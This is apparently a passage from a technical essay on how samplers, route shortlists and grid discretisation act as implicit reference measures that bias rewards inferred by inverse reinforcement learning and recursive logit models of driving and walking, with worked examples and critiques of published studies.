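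Levine and Koltun avoid computing the normalizing integral by using a Laplace approximation around the demonstration. Another shortcut replaces the integral with the single best trajectory. *GoIRL* (2025), a system that predicts where cars will go, rounds trajectories to the cells of a grid and computes soft values there. The remaining option is to replace the integral with a sum over sampled trajectories, which requires choosing a measure, though people often do so without noticing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, writes the normalizer as an integral over trajectories τ with respect to dτ, without naming the measure.

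### The sampler becomes the reference measure

Suppose a planner draws K trajectories τ₁, …, τ_K with density q. For a demonstration ξ, the usual method looks for the reward R that maximizes

exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(τₖ)).

The next step is short and unsourced. As K grows, the sum divided by K approaches ∫ exp(βR(τ)) q(τ) dτ. The numerator has no factor q(ξ), but including one would multiply the likelihood by the same amount under every candidate reward. The best-fitting reward is therefore the one that fits the model

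p(τ) = q(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / ∫ exp(βR(τ′)) q(τ′) dτ′,

in which the sampler is the reference measure. Drawing more samples only makes the fit to this model more precise.

In an invented example, 80 per cent of a planner's trajectories stay in their lane and 20 per cent change lanes. Drivers do each half the time. Let x be the extra βR that the model gives to a lane change, and ignore all other differences. The fit requires

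0.2eˣ / (0.8 + 0.2eˣ) = 0.5,

so eˣ = 4 and x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The drivers appear to like changing lanes, but the 1.39 units only make up for the planner's shortage of lane changes. The next table repeats the calculation for other samplers, and for drivers who change lanes less often.

| Lane changes among the samples | x if drivers change lanes 50% of the time | x if they do so 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
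| 20% | 1.39 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0 | −2.20 |
| 67% | −0.69 | −2.89 |

Despite this error, the model predicts the correct share of lane changes when the reward is used with the sampler it was fitted with. Using the same reward in a planner that samples trajectories with and without lane changes equally often raises the predicted share from 50 to 80 per cent. A planner that maximizes the reward would change lanes whenever all else was equal.

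Most driving studies use a weighted sum of features, such as speed and sideways acceleration, with no separate term for lane changes, so the sampler's influence is spread over several weights. With a single feature, the sign of the weight depends on the sampler, because the log-likelihood is concave and its slope at a weight of zero is the average feature value in the demonstrations minus the average in the samples. A positive weight therefore means only that the feature's average value was higher in the demonstrations than in the planner's samples.

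Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, provide a recent case. They sort highway drivers into three styles and fit a reward to each, using an unweighted sum over smooth polynomial trajectories. The weight on sideways acceleration is positive for all three styles, at 2.90 for cautious drivers, 4.49 for normal ones and 10.10 for aggressive ones. The weight on speed is negative for all three. Taken literally, even cautious drivers enjoy being pushed sideways and would rather go slower. Wang and colleagues interpret the large weight for aggressive drivers as a tendency to change lanes abruptly. That may be true, but samples that were gentler than human driving would also produce positive weights. (The aggressive group also has only seven vehicles, out of about 10,000.)

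They then use these rewards to train simulated drivers with Soft Actor-Critic, which has its own reference measure over accelerations and steering rates. The simulated speeds peak at about 40 metres per second, compared with 35 in the recordings. The change of reference measure is one of several possible causes of the difference.

### A fixed menu of manoeuvres

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses the simplest sampler. Each candidate trajectory lasts five seconds and ends at one of 11 speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above. It ends in either the current lane or an adjacent lane, if there is one. Polynomial curves connect the start to each end point. The method sums over these trajectories without weighting them.

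In a middle lane, 22 of the 33 candidate trajectories are lane changes, as in the last row of the table. In an outside lane, 11 of the 22 are. A driver indifferent to everything would therefore change lanes two thirds of the time in a middle lane and half the time in an outside one. Because the reference measure varies with the state, it affects even a comparison of the same driver in two lanes.

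Counting the candidates in the grid is defensible, because Huang and colleagues assume that drivers imagine a few manoeuvres, evaluate them and pick one. The count is correct if the grid matches what drivers imagine, but the recordings don't show that drivers consider 11 speeds for each lane. The number of speeds doesn't affect the lane shares, since it is the same in every lane. However, offering each lane change at two durations would double the number of lane-change candidates and lower their inferred reward by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

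The recordings come from a stretch of US Highway 101 in the NGSIM data set. For each of 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, the researchers fitted a reward to 35 short trajectories and tested it on 15 others. They measured the distance from the recorded end point to the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories. The average was 2.07 metres with a separate reward for each driver and 2.68 metres with one reward for all drivers. It was 4.50 metres for a pair of standard traffic models and 4.99 metres for a constant-speed model, but these produced only one prediction each, so the comparison favours the learned rewards.

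In one experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the candidates' features without changing the grid. In the main version, surrounding cars braked when the simulated driver cut in. When those cars followed their recorded paths instead, many candidates ended in collisions or near misses. The training error fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres for individual rewards and from 2.68 to 3.17 metres for the shared one. They suspect a biased normalizer. They also caution that the learned reward is somewhat tailored to their set-up, and leave open whether it would work in ordinary reinforcement learning.

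### What the sampler leaves out

In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) build their samples in three steps. A graph search finds collision-free paths, a simulated steering controller smooths them, and the sampler assigns speeds. It computes the fastest speed profile the car's physical limits allow and varies it with polynomial curves. If another car is approaching, the sampler does this once for yielding and once for going first.

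This sampling builds two preferences into the reference measure. None of the samples includes a collision, so the reward doesn't have to account for drivers avoiding collisions. The speeds cluster around the fastest feasible profile because the researchers believe people tend to drive that way. A driver who wants to arrive quickly will therefore look like a typical sample, and the fitted weights may barely reflect that preference. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, use a grid that includes trajectories that crash, and they set the collision penalty by hand at −10.

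*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses a planner that searches forward through combinations of accelerations and wheel angles. It returns about 4,000 trajectories per planning cycle, and the normalizer is an unweighted sum over them. To keep the search manageable, the planner prunes redundant states with low value under its current reward. The reference measure therefore depends on the reward the planner had before learning began.

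They compare this to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Combining such samples with an unweighted sum can be misleading. In an extreme case, suppose the planner drew trajectories with density proportional to exp(βR₀), where R₀ is its current reward. By the derivation above, the fitted model would be proportional to exp(β(R₀ + R)), so the fitted reward R would be only a correction to R₀. If R₀ were already correct, R would be constant. Pruning has a similar but much milder effect because it keeps a variety of behaviours.

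Rosbach and colleagues tested their method on urban roads without other traffic, measuring the distance between the planner's best trajectory and a human driver's path. When they started from random weights, learning reduced the average distance by 73 per cent on straight segments and 43 per cent on curvy ones. When they started from expert-tuned weights, it reduced the distance by 22 and 4 per cent, respectively. They used the planner's trajectories closest to the human's path as demonstrations, so the sampler affected both the demonstrations and the alternatives they were compared with.

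That is good evidence if the goal is to tune this planner, but weaker evidence of what drivers want, because the tests use the learned reward only with the planner that produced the samples. Even that planner drops the factor q when it drives, because it selects the trajectory with the highest reward.

### Re-sampling by features

Of these three studies, only the one by Wu and colleagues corrects for how the samples are distributed. Citing the paper that introduced LESS, they note that an uneven distribution over features biases the probabilities. They divide the feature space into equal-sized bins and re-sample until each bin contains roughly the same number of trajectories. This makes the reference measure approximately flat over the part of the feature space that the planner reaches, but bins it never enters stay empty.

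The data come from roundabouts in the INTERACTION data set. For cars driving freely, the researchers trained on 80 trajectories and tested the step on 33. For interacting cars, they trained on 150 pairs and tested it on 83.

| Test | Log-likelihood without re-sampling | With re-sampling | Average distance without re-sampling | With re-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving freely | −259 | −239 | 0.26 m | 0.21 m |
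| Interacting | −557 | −516 | 0.067 m | 0.072 m |

The likelihoods are difficult to interpret as support for re-sampling because they depend on the sample set as well as on the learned reward. Each one is the exponentiated reward of the human trajectory divided by the sum of exponentiated rewards over the human and sampled trajectories. If the figures are totals, the gain for free driving is about 0.61 per trajectory. Discarding 46 per cent of the samples at random would give nearly the same gain without improving the reward. The distances don't have this problem, and by that measure re-sampling helped when cars drove freely but made little difference when they interacted.

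The comparison with other methods calls for similar caution. Wu and colleagues' method had the highest likelihood in both settings, but they computed every method's likelihood with samples from their own planner, and only their method had been fitted to such samples. On distance, where lower is better, it narrowly beat the Laplace approximation for free driving (0.21 metres versus 0.23) and beat it more clearly for interacting cars (0.066 metres versus 0.14).

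Like LESS, this method depends on how the analyst defines the features. Wu and colleagues use squared acceleration, whereas Huang and colleagues use its absolute value. Among constant-acceleration trajectories with the maximum scaled to 1, half have an acceleration above 0.71 if the samples are spread evenly over squared acceleration, but only 29 per cent do if they are spread evenly over acceleration itself. With the squared feature, the analyst therefore infers an extra dislike of hard acceleration, worth ln(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.88 units of βR. Wu and colleagues' largest weight is on longitudinal acceleration, and some of it may come from squaring the feature. They acknowledge that Euclidean distance between features may not be the best metric.

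### Dividing by the sampling density

The standard correction is importance weighting, which divides each term by the density with which the sampler draws it:

Z ≈ (1/K) Σ exp(βR(τₖ)) / q(τₖ).

The average now approaches ∫ exp(βR(τ)) dτ, which does not depend on q. In the lane-change example, each lane change gets four times the weight of each trajectory that stays in its lane, which removes the spurious 1.39 units.

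In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel use these weights to teach a robot arm tasks such as placing a dish in a rack. Their method alternates between updating the reward and retraining the sampler to favour trajectories that the current reward rates highly. Retraining the sampler this way would be self-defeating with an unweighted sum, as the extreme case of the pruning planner showed, but dividing by q removes the effect. They report that leaving out the weights, as some earlier work had suggested, gives an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good rewards. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this correction.

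The weights cause trouble if the sampler rarely draws trajectories that the reward rates highly. If only one sample in a thousand is a lane change, that sample counts about a thousand times as much as the others, and the estimate depends on whether one turns up. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, reduce this risk by mixing demonstrations into the samples and dividing by the average of the two densities. They also show that the method is equivalent to training a classifier to tell human trajectories from generated ones, with the probability of "human" set to

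(exp(βR)/Z) / (exp(βR)/Z + q).

The best classifier has exp(βR)/Z equal to the density of human trajectories, whatever the sampler's density q is. So the sampler affects how hard the reward is to learn, but not which reward is correct.

An overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as q is positive for every trajectory. The driving samplers don't meet this condition. Huang and colleagues' planner can produce at most 33 of the infinitely many trajectories from a given starting point, and Wu and colleagues' planner never produces a collision. A density would also be hard to work out for trajectories that have gone through a graph search, smoothing or pruning. This may be one reason driving researchers leave out the weights. Wu and colleagues did test guided cost learning on their data, and its average error was 3.73 metres, against 0.21 for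 their own method. But it had to learn a neural network from 80 trajectories without hand-chosen features, so the result is only weak evidence about the weights.

Even perfect weights give a measure that is uniform only in the coordinates used to define q, because changing coordinates multiplies q by a Jacobian factor.

Suppose that lane changes take between 3 and 6 seconds and all have the same shape. One analyst describes them by their duration T, and another by their peak sideways acceleration, which is proportional to 1/T². Under a measure that is flat in duration, lane changes of less than 4 seconds make up a third of the total. Under one that is flat in acceleration, they make up

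(1/9 − 1/16) / (1/9 − 1/36) ≈ 58 per cent.

Even with perfectly weighted samples, the two analysts can disagree by ln 2.8 ≈ 1.03 units of βR about how much drivers like quick lane changes, which is most of the size of the original error.

### Stating the reference openly

Since some reference measure is unavoidable, an analyst can also choose one deliberately and report it. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that gives a distribution Q over trajectories. They look for the distribution closest to Q, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average features match the demonstrations to within a tolerance. With f(τ) for the features and θ for their weights, the solution is

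P(τ) ∝ Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)).

Q is the product of two factors, the baseline's action probabilities U(τ) and the probabilities D(τ) with which the world responds. If the analyst draws samples with another policy π, each sample gets the weight

(U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ · f(τ)).

Because D cancels, the method doesn't need a model of the car or the road. The method also separates the reference measure, U, from π, which is used only to compute the normalizer. An unweighted sum combines these two roles. With them separated, an engineer can change π to save time without changing the reward that the method is meant to estimate.

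The tolerance adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. When there are few demonstrations, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and the model towards the baseline. In the lane-change example, an analyst who declares the 80/20 split as the baseline still gets 1.39, but the number now clearly means that these drivers' odds of changing lanes are four times the baseline's.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack, a grid world and a task in which a robot swings a ball on a string into a cup. With 10 recorded human movements as demonstrations for the robot task, the learned reward led to success in every trial after 1,000 sampled trajectories. None of the tests compares two baselines, so they support the algorithm more than any particular choice of Q.

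*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) also treats each trajectory's weight in the normalizer as a design choice, and leaves some trajectories out to save computation. By the argument above, such weights define a reference measure too, even if their purpose is computational.

### When the reference comes from past behaviour

An obvious candidate for the baseline is what people usually do. Halperin (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing*, models how much mobile data a customer uses each day, with a benchmark policy that gives some probability to using no data and spreads the rest over positive amounts according to truncated normal distributions. The benchmark depends on the remaining allowance, the days left in the month and the price of extra data. Its form lets Halperin compute the normalizer for each day exactly,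 without sampling.

The same shape makes it easy to see how the benchmark and the utility share the work. Ignore the allowance and the truncation, and let the utility of using an amount a be ba − ½ca². Let the benchmark be normal with mean b₀/c₀ and variance 1/c₀. Multiplying the benchmark by the exponential of the utility gives a normal distribution with

mean (b₀ + b)/(c₀ + c) and variance 1/(c₀ + c).

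Choices reveal only the sums b₀ + b and c₀ + c. In the simulations, Halperin sets each benchmark parameter, including price sensitivity, equal to the corresponding utility parameter. An analyst who assumed a flat benchmark would infer twice the price sensitivity, 0.33 instead of 0.17, from the same customers. If the analyst instead fitted the benchmark to reproduce the customers' past use exactly, b and c would both be zero, and the model would predict their behaviour perfectly while attributing no preferences to them.

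This is the main objection to fitting the reference to past behaviour. People's habits already reflect what they want, so the reference absorbs their preferences. How much this matters depends on the use of the reward. Suppose that the whole population of drivers has density proportional to m(τ) exp(βR_pop(τ)), and that one driver's density has R_driver in place of R_pop. With the population as the baseline, the fitted exponent is

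β(R_driver(τ) − R_pop(τ)),

up to a constant. The measure m has cancelled. If drivers in general change lanes in 10 per cent of situations and this driver does so in 20 per cent, the difference in log odds is ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81, whatever coordinates the analyst uses. A reference fitted to other people's behaviour is therefore a good way to describe how one driver differs from the rest.

The benchmark should come from a large group, though. In Halperin's simulations, parameter estimates from ten months of one customer's data mostly had a standard deviation about as large as their average, so customers with identical preferences looked different. A benchmark fitted to each customer's own history would contain much of this noise.

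The difference R_driver − R_pop leaves out preferences that all drivers share. If all drivers are equally keen to avoid collisions, the difference includes no penalty for collisions, and a car that maximized it would be dangerous. To make a car drive like this driver, one has to keep the baseline, for instance by sampling trajectories from Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) instead of maximizing θ · f(τ). Learning why drivers in general avoid collisions, or how much delay they would accept to do so, requires a reference that doesn't already include that avoidance.

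## Route choice on road networks and grids

The driving studies in the last section sampled trajectories because they couldn't sum over all of them. On a road map, a route is a sequence of links, so an analyst can compute the sum exactly and the result doesn't depend on a sampler. But the sum counts every route once, so the reference measure depends on how the map divides space into nodes and links.

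### A softmax over every route

Recursive logit, which Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes a traveller who chooses one link at a time. The log-sum value V(i) at each node i follows the soft Bellman equation, with link costs as negative rewards and no discounting. With β = 1,

V(i) = log Σ exp(−cost(i, j) + V(j)), summing over the links out of i,

and V is zero at the destination. The probability of taking the link from i to j is exp(−cost(i, j) + V(j) − V(i)). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every V except the first, which leaves

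P(route) = exp(−total cost) / exp(V(origin)).

Choosing link by link therefore gives the same route probabilities as a softmax over complete routes, with exp(V(origin)) as the normalizer. Substituting z = exp(V) turns the recursion into a system of linear equations, which can be solved without listing any routes.

The routes include those with loops. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, give an example with four routes of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, whose weights add up to 0.206, and then add a link that creates a loop of length 3.5. Each lap multiplies a route's weight by e^(−3.5), or 0.030, so the weights for all numbers of laps form a geometric series that sums to 0.206/(1 − 0.030) = 0.212. The four original routes keep 97 per cent of the probability, and routes with two or more laps get about 0.09 per cent.

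Zimmermann and Frejinger also point out that recursive logit is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes in 2008. The two fields developed the same model independently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) gives the conditions: each action must lead to a known next state, there must be no discounting, and the normalizer must be finite. If an action's outcome is random, the cancellation no longer works in this form.

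Before recursive logit, analysts usually applied softmax to a shortlist of plausible routes. A shortlist is also a reference measure that gives zero weight to the omitted routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with 15 routes and a true travel-time coefficient of −2. With a shortlist of five routes, plus the observed route if it was missing, the estimation did not converge and gave a coefficient of +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer travel times. Recursive logit gave −2.15. When the simulated travellers ignored the three worst routes, recursive logit gave −2.04, even though it still included those routes.

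That is a good argument against short lists, but it doesn't show that including every route is always harmless. There were only three superfluous routes, all very unattractive, whereas a fine grid has an enormous number.

### How many staircases lead to a goal

Suppose a walker crosses an open square, which an analyst has divided into cells of 1 metre. The walker can step only to a cell that shares an edge with the current one. Goal A is 20 cells due east, and goal B is 10 cells east and 10 north. Both are 20 steps away. (The grid calculations from here on have no source behind them, unless one is named.)

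Only one 20-step route leads to A. A 20-step route to B can take its 10 eastward and 10 northward steps in any order, which gives 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 routes. Over these shortest routes alone, the log-sum value of B exceeds that of A by ln 184,756, or 12.1. Transport planners measure accessibility by the log-sum value at the origin, so they would rate B as far more accessible than A, although both are 20 steps away. With half-metre cells, A still has one shortest route but B has about 1.4 × 10¹¹, and the difference in log-sum value rises to 25.6.

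The count also affects what an observer infers about the walker's goal. Suppose the observer initially considers A and B equally likely, then sees the walker go 5 metres east. Someone heading for A along a shortest route always does this, but only 3,003 of the 184,756 routes to B begin with five eastward steps, so the odds are 62 to 1 in favour of A. With half-metre cells, the same movement takes ten steps and the odds become 4,588 to 1.

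The observer becomes more confident because most orderings of the steps mix east and north thoroughly. Under the model, a walker going to B will therefore probably stay near the diagonal, and this probability rises as the grid gets finer. But walking east along one side of the square and then turning north is a simple route, and it is equally short on this grid.

Inferred preferences also change with cell size. Suppose half of the people going to B take one of the two routes with a single turn. An analyst fits a penalty per turn to this share, again counting only shortest routes. The fitted penalty is about 2.8 units per turn with 1-metre cells and 3.5 with half-metre cells. The finer grid has more routes with many turns, so the analyst has to assume a stronger dislike of turning to match the same share.

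On a real street grid, the blocks determine the cell size and a person could turn at each corner, so counting routes is easier to defend there. It still assumes that people treat all 184,756 orderings as separate options.

### When the sum over routes is infinite

The loop in the four-node example did little harm, because it was the only one and each lap was expensive. On an unbounded grid there are 4ⁿ walks of n steps from any cell. If the cells have size h and walking costs c per metre, each of these walks has weight exp(−chn), and together they have weight

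(4e^(−ch))ⁿ.

On a square grid with cells h metres wide and a cost of c per metre, there are 4ⁿ walks of n steps from a given cell, and their total weight is (4e^(−ch))ⁿ. If ch is greater than ln 4 ≈ 1.386, these totals shrink geometrically as n grows, and their sum is finite. Only some of the walks end at the goal, but their number grows at the same exponential rate. When ch is less than ln 4, the number of these walks therefore grows faster than the weight of each one shrinks, and the sum over them is infinite. At a cost of 2 per metre, the model is undefined for cells smaller than about 0.69 metres.

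Walls around the grid barely lower the threshold. On a 10-by-10 grid it is at most ln(4 cos(π/11)) ≈ 1.345, and it approaches ln 4 as the same room is divided into smaller cells. Ruling out immediate U-turns leaves three options per step, which lowers the threshold to ln 3 and the smallest cell to 0.55 metres.

Oyama (2023), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, gives the general condition. The model has a solution if the matrix of link weights exp(−cost) has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) below 1. Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted recursive path choice models*, proved a stricter condition that is easier to check, which is that the weights of the available next links sum to less than 1 everywhere. On the unbounded grid this sum is 4e^(−ch), so both conditions require ch > ln 4. On real networks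 the two conditions can differ. In one of Oyama's fitted models, 94.2 per cent of links met the stricter condition and the largest sum was 1.503, but the model still had a solution.

An algorithm can also fail to find a solution that exists. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess for V and repeatedly applies the recursion. Yao and Zhang (*Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, 2026) explain that without discounting, an update is not guaranteed to bring two different guesses closer together, so the method may not converge. Mai and Frejinger found that a least-squares method outperformed two versions of value iteration on two real data sets. A better algorithm can't help if the sum is infinite. Solving the linear equations directly may still return numbers, but they are meaningless. For example, with a single loop of weight 1.5, the geometric series formula divides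 by 1 − 1.5 and gives a negative z, which has no logarithm.

The problem is most common during estimation, when the computer tries many parameter values. Oyama simulated travellers on the Sioux Falls test network who disliked longer roads but liked high-capacity ones. The model had a solution at the true parameter values, but the search reached values where it had none, and ordinary estimation failed in all ten samples. Earlier studies had often avoided this by including only road features that travellers dislike and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns.

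### Limiting the routes

Oyama's remedy limits the number of links in a route, so there are finitely many routes and the sum over them is always finite. The value of a place then depends on how many steps the traveller has left, and a computer can calculate it backwards from the last step. The places within reach at each step form a prism in space and time, which gives the method its name. In the Sioux Falls test, the prism method recovered the true parameters in all ten samples.

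He also applied it to 410 walks through the centre of Yokohama. Once the model allowed people to like streets with greenery, ordinary estimation failed from 41 starting points. It succeeded when he started it from the prism estimates, so the two reference measures can be compared on the same data. The next table shows the results, with the last two columns calculated from the estimates. The limit is the minimum number of links multiplied by the detour factor, raised where necessary to fit the observed walks.

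| Routes allowed | Cost of 10 metres | Cost of a crosswalk | Crosswalk in metres of walking | Discount on length for greenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour factor 1.25 | 0.265 | 0.785 | 30 | 18% |
| Detour factor 2 | 0.284 | 0.817 | 29 | 18% |
| All routes | 0.318 | 0.936 | 29 | 17% |

The penalty for walking is 20 per cent higher when the model includes all routes than under the tightest limit, but the trade-offs barely change. As the reference measure includes more long detours, all the penalties must rise to keep people off them, which amounts to a higher β. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that a crosswalk is worth about 30 metres of walking here, but much less confident about how consistently people follow their preferences.

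In the Yokohama estimates, the cost for all routes is about 0.032 per metre. At that cost, a four-neighbour grid would need cells of at least 44 metres to reach the threshold, which is too large to describe a walk across a public square.

With a detour factor of 1.34, the prism model predicted held-out walks better than the unrestricted model did. Its average log-likelihood was −3.705 per walk, compared with −3.977. But a tight limit can exclude routes that people take. In one test, the tightest prisms excluded an average of 22 per cent of the held-out walks.

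Using a prism also doesn't make a very fine grid reasonable. With half-metre cells and a disutility of 2 per metre, allowing two more steps multiplies the number of walks by roughly 16 or more and the weight of each by e^(−2), so their total weight more than doubles. Most of the probability then falls on walks about as long as the limit allows. The model is well defined, but the limit determines how far it predicts people will walk.

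*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) replaces the limit on links with a budget for time, energy or another resource. Whether a link is available then depends on how the traveller got there. In the paper's example, with a budget of 12, a traveller who reaches a junction directly can choose between two links to the destination, while one who took a detour has enough left only for the link that uses less. The state therefore includes the amount used so far. If the amounts used are positive and discrete, the model always has a unique solution, which equals a softmax over the routes within the budget. Such a budget describes which routes a driver can take in an electric car with a limited battery, but when an analyst picks it to make the sum finite, it is an assumption about the reference measure, much like a shortlist.

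*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) presents another method that leaves the reference measure unchanged. It searches for the preferences and the values V at the same time, with the recursion as a constraint. Relaxing the recursion's equations to inequalities makes the problem convex, and the paper reports accuracy comparable to the older method without its convergence failures. This removes the problem of the search straying into impossible parameter values, but it can't produce a model where none exists. The relaxed constraint requires each z(i) to be at least the sum of exp(−cost) × z(j) over its outgoing links. Substituting this inequality into itself repeatedly shows that z(i) must be at least the sum over all routes, so no finite z satisfies the constraint if that sum is infinite.

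Yao and Zhang instead change the choice rule by replacing the entropy term behind the softmax with other convex functions, and they give conditions for a unique solution. A softmax gives every link a positive probability, however bad the link is, while some of these functions allow zero probabilities. Long detours can then receive zero probability without a limit set in advance, but the result is no longer a Boltzmann choice model.

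### Grid distance and straight-line distance

In the open square, B is 10 metres east and 10 metres north, which is 14.1 metres away in a straight line. Every four-neighbour route to B is at least 20 metres long. Halving the cell size makes a staircase route look more like a diagonal line but doesn't shorten it, because the eastward and northward steps must still add up to 10 metres each. Whatever the cell size, the shortest grid route is 41 per cent too long along the diagonal and exact along the axes.

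An analyst who measures routes by their length on the grid will therefore think that A and B are equally far away. If people go to B more often because it is actually closer, the analyst has to attribute this to a preference for B itself or for its direction.

Allowing diagonal steps reduces the largest error to 8 per cent, and adding the knight's moves from chess reduces it to under 3 per cent. Refinement doesn't remove these errors either. More directions also mean more walks. With eight neighbours, the model exists only if

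4e^(−ch) + 4e^(−√2 ch) < 1,

which requires ch to exceed about 1.78. At a cost of 2 per metre, the smallest possible cell grows from 0.69 to 0.89 metres, so a better approximation of distance makes the problem of infinite sums worse.

On the four-neighbour grid, the number of routes partly makes up for the error in distance. Routes along the diagonal are too long, but there are more of them. To see the net effect on V, try z = exp(−ax − by) in the linear equations, where x and y are the number of cells between the walker and a distant goal. This works if

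2 cosh a + 2 cosh b = e^(ch).

By symmetry, b = 0 for a goal along the x-axis and a = b for a goal along the diagonal. The table shows how much the log-sum value falls for each extra metre of straight-line distance, with a cost of 2 per metre.

| Cell size | Along an axis | Along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.98 | 2.34 |
| 1 m | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 m | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 m | no model | no model |

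With 0.75-metre cells, V is almost the same in every direction. But it falls with distance less than half as fast as it should, because the number of detours grows with distance and each one adds to V. Slightly smaller cells bring the model to the threshold beyond which it doesn't exist.

### Subtracting the number of outgoing links

Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, change the reference measure at each junction. Their model adapts Fudenberg and Strzalecki's theory of choice aversion, according to which people may dislike having to choose from many options. At a node with n outgoing links, it subtracts κ log n from the log-sum value:

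V(i) = log Σ exp(−cost(i, j) + V(j)) − κ log n.

At κ = 0 this is recursive logit. At κ = 1 the subtraction divides the sum by n, so V is the logarithm of an average. A route's weight is then exp(−total cost) multiplied by 1/n for each node on the route. The product of the 1/n factors is the probability of taking that route by choosing a link uniformly at random at each node. Going from κ = 0 to κ = 1 therefore changes the reference measure from one that counts every route once to one that weights each route by this probability.

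Knies and colleagues use a small network to show how this deals with overlap, a version of the duplicates problem from the robot-arm section. One road goes straight to the destination, and the other splits near the end into two short branches. All three routes have equal cost. Recursive logit gives each route a probability of one third. With κ = 1, the separate road gets one half and the two overlapping routes get one quarter each.

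In ordinary recursive logit, an extra link always raises V. With the penalty, it does so only if the share of people at the node who take it exceeds 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ, where n is the number of links before the addition. At κ = 1 this threshold is 1/(n + 1), so the new link has to be better than the average of the existing ones. Closing a link at a junction can also draw people towards that junction. In one of their examples with κ = 1, removing one of three links reduced the use of every route that avoided the junction by 8 per cent.

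They estimated κ at 0.20 (standard error 0.04) from 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 links. Adding link size, an older correction that penalizes links with high expected traffic, raised the estimate to 0.62. Both estimates are well below full subtraction, and there are reasons to doubt that they measure aversion to choice.

The models also include a fixed cost per link, and the penalty mostly replaces part of it. Each link in Borlänge leads to 2.9 others on average, and ln 2.9 is about 1.06. Adding the penalty lowers the fixed cost from 1.155 to 0.936, but the penalty at an average junction is about 0.21, so the total is still about 1.15. The two effects can be estimated separately only because the number of exits varies between junctions. The penalty may also partly reflect how slow or awkward junctions with many exits are to drive through, since the models omit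 the turn angles that earlier studies of the same data included.

The penalty improved the fit only slightly. The measure of fit, for which lower is better, fell from 5.648 to 5.627 with the penalty, to 4.874 with link size, and to 4.978 with both. The model with both includes the link-size model as a special case, so it can't fit worse at its best parameter values. The search apparently stopped short of the optimum, so the estimate of 0.62 is unreliable. In tests on held-out trips, the three models without combined corrections performed similarly. The penalty's clearest advantage was speed, with estimation taking 86 seconds compared with about an hour for link size.

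On a four-neighbour grid, every node has four exits, so the penalty adds κ ln 4 to the cost of each step. The model then exists if ch exceeds (1 − κ) ln 4. At κ = 1, any positive cost is enough. With the Borlänge estimate of κ = 0.20 and a cost of 2 per metre, the smallest cell for which the model exists is 0.56 metres, compared with 0.69 metres without the penalty.

The penalty doesn't correct for the number of staircases, because all 184,756 routes to B have 20 steps and so receive the same penalty. The odds stay at 62 to 1 and 4,588 to 1. If the analyst first deletes every link that doesn't lie on a shortest route to the goal, the odds change but still depend on the cell size. Someone going to B then has two options at each of the first steps, so the odds at κ = 1 are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, with 1-metre cells and 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, with half-metre cells.

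Full subtraction also makes V fall faster with distance as the cells shrink. With c = 2 per metre, each extra metre along an axis lowers V by 3.3 with 1-metre cells, 4.3 with half-metre cells and 9.1 with 10-centimetre cells. This is because a person who chooses directions at random rarely keeps going the same way, and smaller cells require more consecutive steps in the right direction. An analyst who refines the grid would have to lower c to compensate.

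On road maps, the uniform draw depends on how the mapmaker draws a junction. Suppose four equally good roads leave a crossroads. If the map shows the crossroads as a single node, each road gets a quarter of the drivers at κ = 1. If the map splits it into two nodes joined by a short one-way link of negligible disutility, with two roads leaving each node, drivers arriving at the first node choose among two roads and the link. The roads at the first node then get a third each, and those at the second get a sixth each. Counting routes instead gives each road a quarter on both maps. With κ = 0.2, the shares on the second map would be 27, 27, 23 and 23 per cent, so the effect is modest at the level of κ estimated in Borlänge.

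The direction of travel matters too. If drivers go through the three-route network in reverse, they face all three roads at the start, and the two overlapping routes then merge without any further choice. At κ = 1, each route then has probability 1/3, whereas in the original direction the separate road has probability 1/2 and the other two routes have 1/4 each. This difference could be real if drivers choose at each junction, but if they compare whole routes before they leave, it comes only from the order of choices in the model.

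## Predicting where a walking person will go

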